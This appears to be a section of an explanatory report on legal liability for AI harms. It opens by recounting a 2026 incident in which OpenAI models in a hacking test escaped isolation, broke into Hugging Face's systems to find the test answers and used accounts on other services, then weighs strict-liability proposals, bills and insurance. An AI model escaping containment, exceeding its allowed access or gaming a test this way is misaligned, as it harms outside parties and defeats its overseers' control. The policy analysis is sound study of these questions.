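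### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but meant to keep the models isolated from the internet. OpenAI (2026) later found that they had also used accounts on four other services. The main model involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

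Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Its investigators connected this to Hugging Face the next day, and the company made its part public on 21 July. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

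In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen a model reach the internet when it should not have been able to. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of this, and the tests resumed. One part of the company therefore had information that another part needed.

Reports such as Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, use the phrase "went rogue", which Singhal criticises for drawing attention away from people's decisions. In this case, OpenAI's staff had decided to run the test and had chosen how to contain the models and which safeguards to leave off. No customer had bought the prototype, and no user had misused it. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so it could not say that it had no control over its model's use. Liability for defects also fits poorly, because it mostly concerns products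 that a company has put on the market.

But given the signs in May, Hugging Face might be able to show that OpenAI was negligent, so the incident is not a clear example of harm without fault. The better argument for liability without fault is that OpenAI held the evidence, and outsiders know about those signs because it published them. A small firm without Hugging Face's security staff might never have found out which company was behind the break-in, let alone what that company's employees had noticed two months before.

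### Proposals to extend or limit liability

Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, the traditional American term for activities like blasting. Developers admit that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that no safeguard is perfect, so some risk remains however careful they are. Under his proposal, a victim might claim full compensation from either the company hosting the model or whoever was using it. Judges and juries would not have to work out from the latest research what counts as reasonable care.

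He acknowledges the obstacle that the rule traditionally covers injuries and property damage, not stolen data. The rule also requires the activity to be uncommon, which could be another obstacle because so many people use ChatGPT. A court could more easily apply the rule to something narrower, such as testing a powerful model's hacking ability with its safeguards off. Very few organisations do this, and they run the test because of the danger.

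The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a bill that the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written for legislators to adopt. The bill would cover only general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Their developers would be liable, even if they were not at fault, if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. These totals could come from one event or build up over 12 months. Developers could not defend themselves by saying that the model had acted on its own or unexpectedly, so they could not use Matthias's argument to avoid paying compensation.

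The bill would not have helped Hugging Face, whose losses were apparently far below those thresholds. Two proposals in Congress come closer. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The other is the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). By early December lawmakers were circulating a discussion draft for comment before formally introducing the bill.

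According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party. However, liability for unintended actions is not necessarily liability without fault, because most careless harm is also unintended. Much would depend on whether the final wording let developers defend themselves by proving they had taken care.

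Illinois has considered a bill that would do nearly the opposite. Under *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms are those in which at least 100 people die or are seriously injured, or property damage exceeds $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). A developer could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, which would cost little extra for a company that already follows them to sell in Europe.

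OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". A limit on liability has some merit, since a criminal might misuse a model despite sensible safeguards, and one enormous lawsuit could then destroy a company that had done little wrong. But the bill would also protect careless developers. A developer whose negligence killed 99 people could owe their families compensation, but might owe nothing to anyone if it killed 100. The bill could also reward ignorance, because it is hard to prove that a company was reckless about a danger it never looked for.

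The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, when the deadline for committee action ran out. In July, Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires independent audits and more internal reporting by whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Proposal | Who would pay | Whether taking care would be a defence | Effect for Hugging Face |
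|---|---|---|---|
| Porcaro's | The hosting company or the model's user | No | It could claim only if courts extended the rule beyond physical harm |
| The Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | No | None, because its losses were too small |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers | Depends on the final wording | It could probably claim |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody, if the developer met the conditions | A developer would be safe even if it had been careless | None, so the ordinary law would apply |

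### Incentives, compensation and insurance

The main economic argument for strict liability is that it gives companies a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, even when they are already careful. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, but each hacking test still has a 1 in 200 chance of a break-in that costs outsiders $10 million, so each test costs outsiders $50,000 on average. If a test is worth $30,000 to the developer, it will run the test under negligence law, because it was careful and won't have to pay. Under strict liability, it would cancel the test or find a safer way to do it.

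But hacking tests also benefit people outside the company. OpenAI's tests show what attackers may soon be able to do, and the company passes on the flaws it finds. If each test were worth $40,000 to everyone else, the total benefit would be $70,000, and the test would be worth running despite the average harm of $50,000. Strict liability would still lead the developer to cancel it, because the developer's own benefit is only $30,000. A government that wanted such tests could pay for some of them, or provide a properly isolated place to run them.

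Strict liability would make it easier for victims to get compensation, as long as the company could pay. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of harm, its victims could together recover at most a tenth of their losses. Liability would also have a limited deterrent effect, because the developer could not lose more than it was worth, a problem Coffee calls the deterrence trap.

Compulsory insurance would help, partly because an insurer can inspect a company and charge it more for running risky tests. But insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and there are few for AI disasters. The Future of Life Institute says that one failure could do more harm than any insurer can absorb. Operators of American nuclear power stations have a similar problem. They have to buy insurance, and after a serious accident they would all pay into a shared fund, up to a limit set by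 law. AI developers could have a similar fund, but the public would bear any losses above the limit.

### Who should carry the risk

Strict liability could ruin small developers, so the institute's bill exempts start-ups, universities and firms that only build on or deploy someone else's model. It would also cancel contracts that make a smaller firm cover a large developer's liability. A volunteer who rewrote twelve lines of a library would not be liable under the bill.

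The bill is stricter with companies that release a powerful model's weights. For five years, they would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or a version someone else had adapted. Unlike the EU's new Directive, this rule would not reward developers for giving up control, and it would give them a reason to take more care before a release they cannot reverse. However, fewer companies would probably release their best models, and small firms and researchers depend on those releases.

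Porcaro's proposal has no such exemptions. If a freelance statistician left an AI agent working overnight and it broke into a hospital's records, the hospital might be able to claim all its losses from her, even if she had given the agent a harmless task and followed the instructions. She could try to recover a share from the hosting company if she could afford the lawsuit. The rule would be fairer if it applied to the companies that train and host the models, and left users liable only for carelessness.

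The case for strict liability is weaker still against an employed modeller. Strict liability gives whoever runs an activity a reason to do less of it or make it safer, but she usually doesn't decide how many tests to run or how much to spend on containing them. Her employer also keeps the profits and is far better able to pay. Rylands was liable because he owned the reservoir, and the rule did not extend to the labourers who helped dig it.

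Making the company pay regardless of fault could also help its modellers be honest. Under negligence law, an employee who admits that she noticed something odd in May may provide the evidence that loses the company its case. If the company has to pay anyway, it has less reason to discourage her from admitting it, though it may still want to avoid embarrassment or a fine. But paying compensation or a fine would not by itself reveal why the May warning did not reach the managers who let the tests resume in July.
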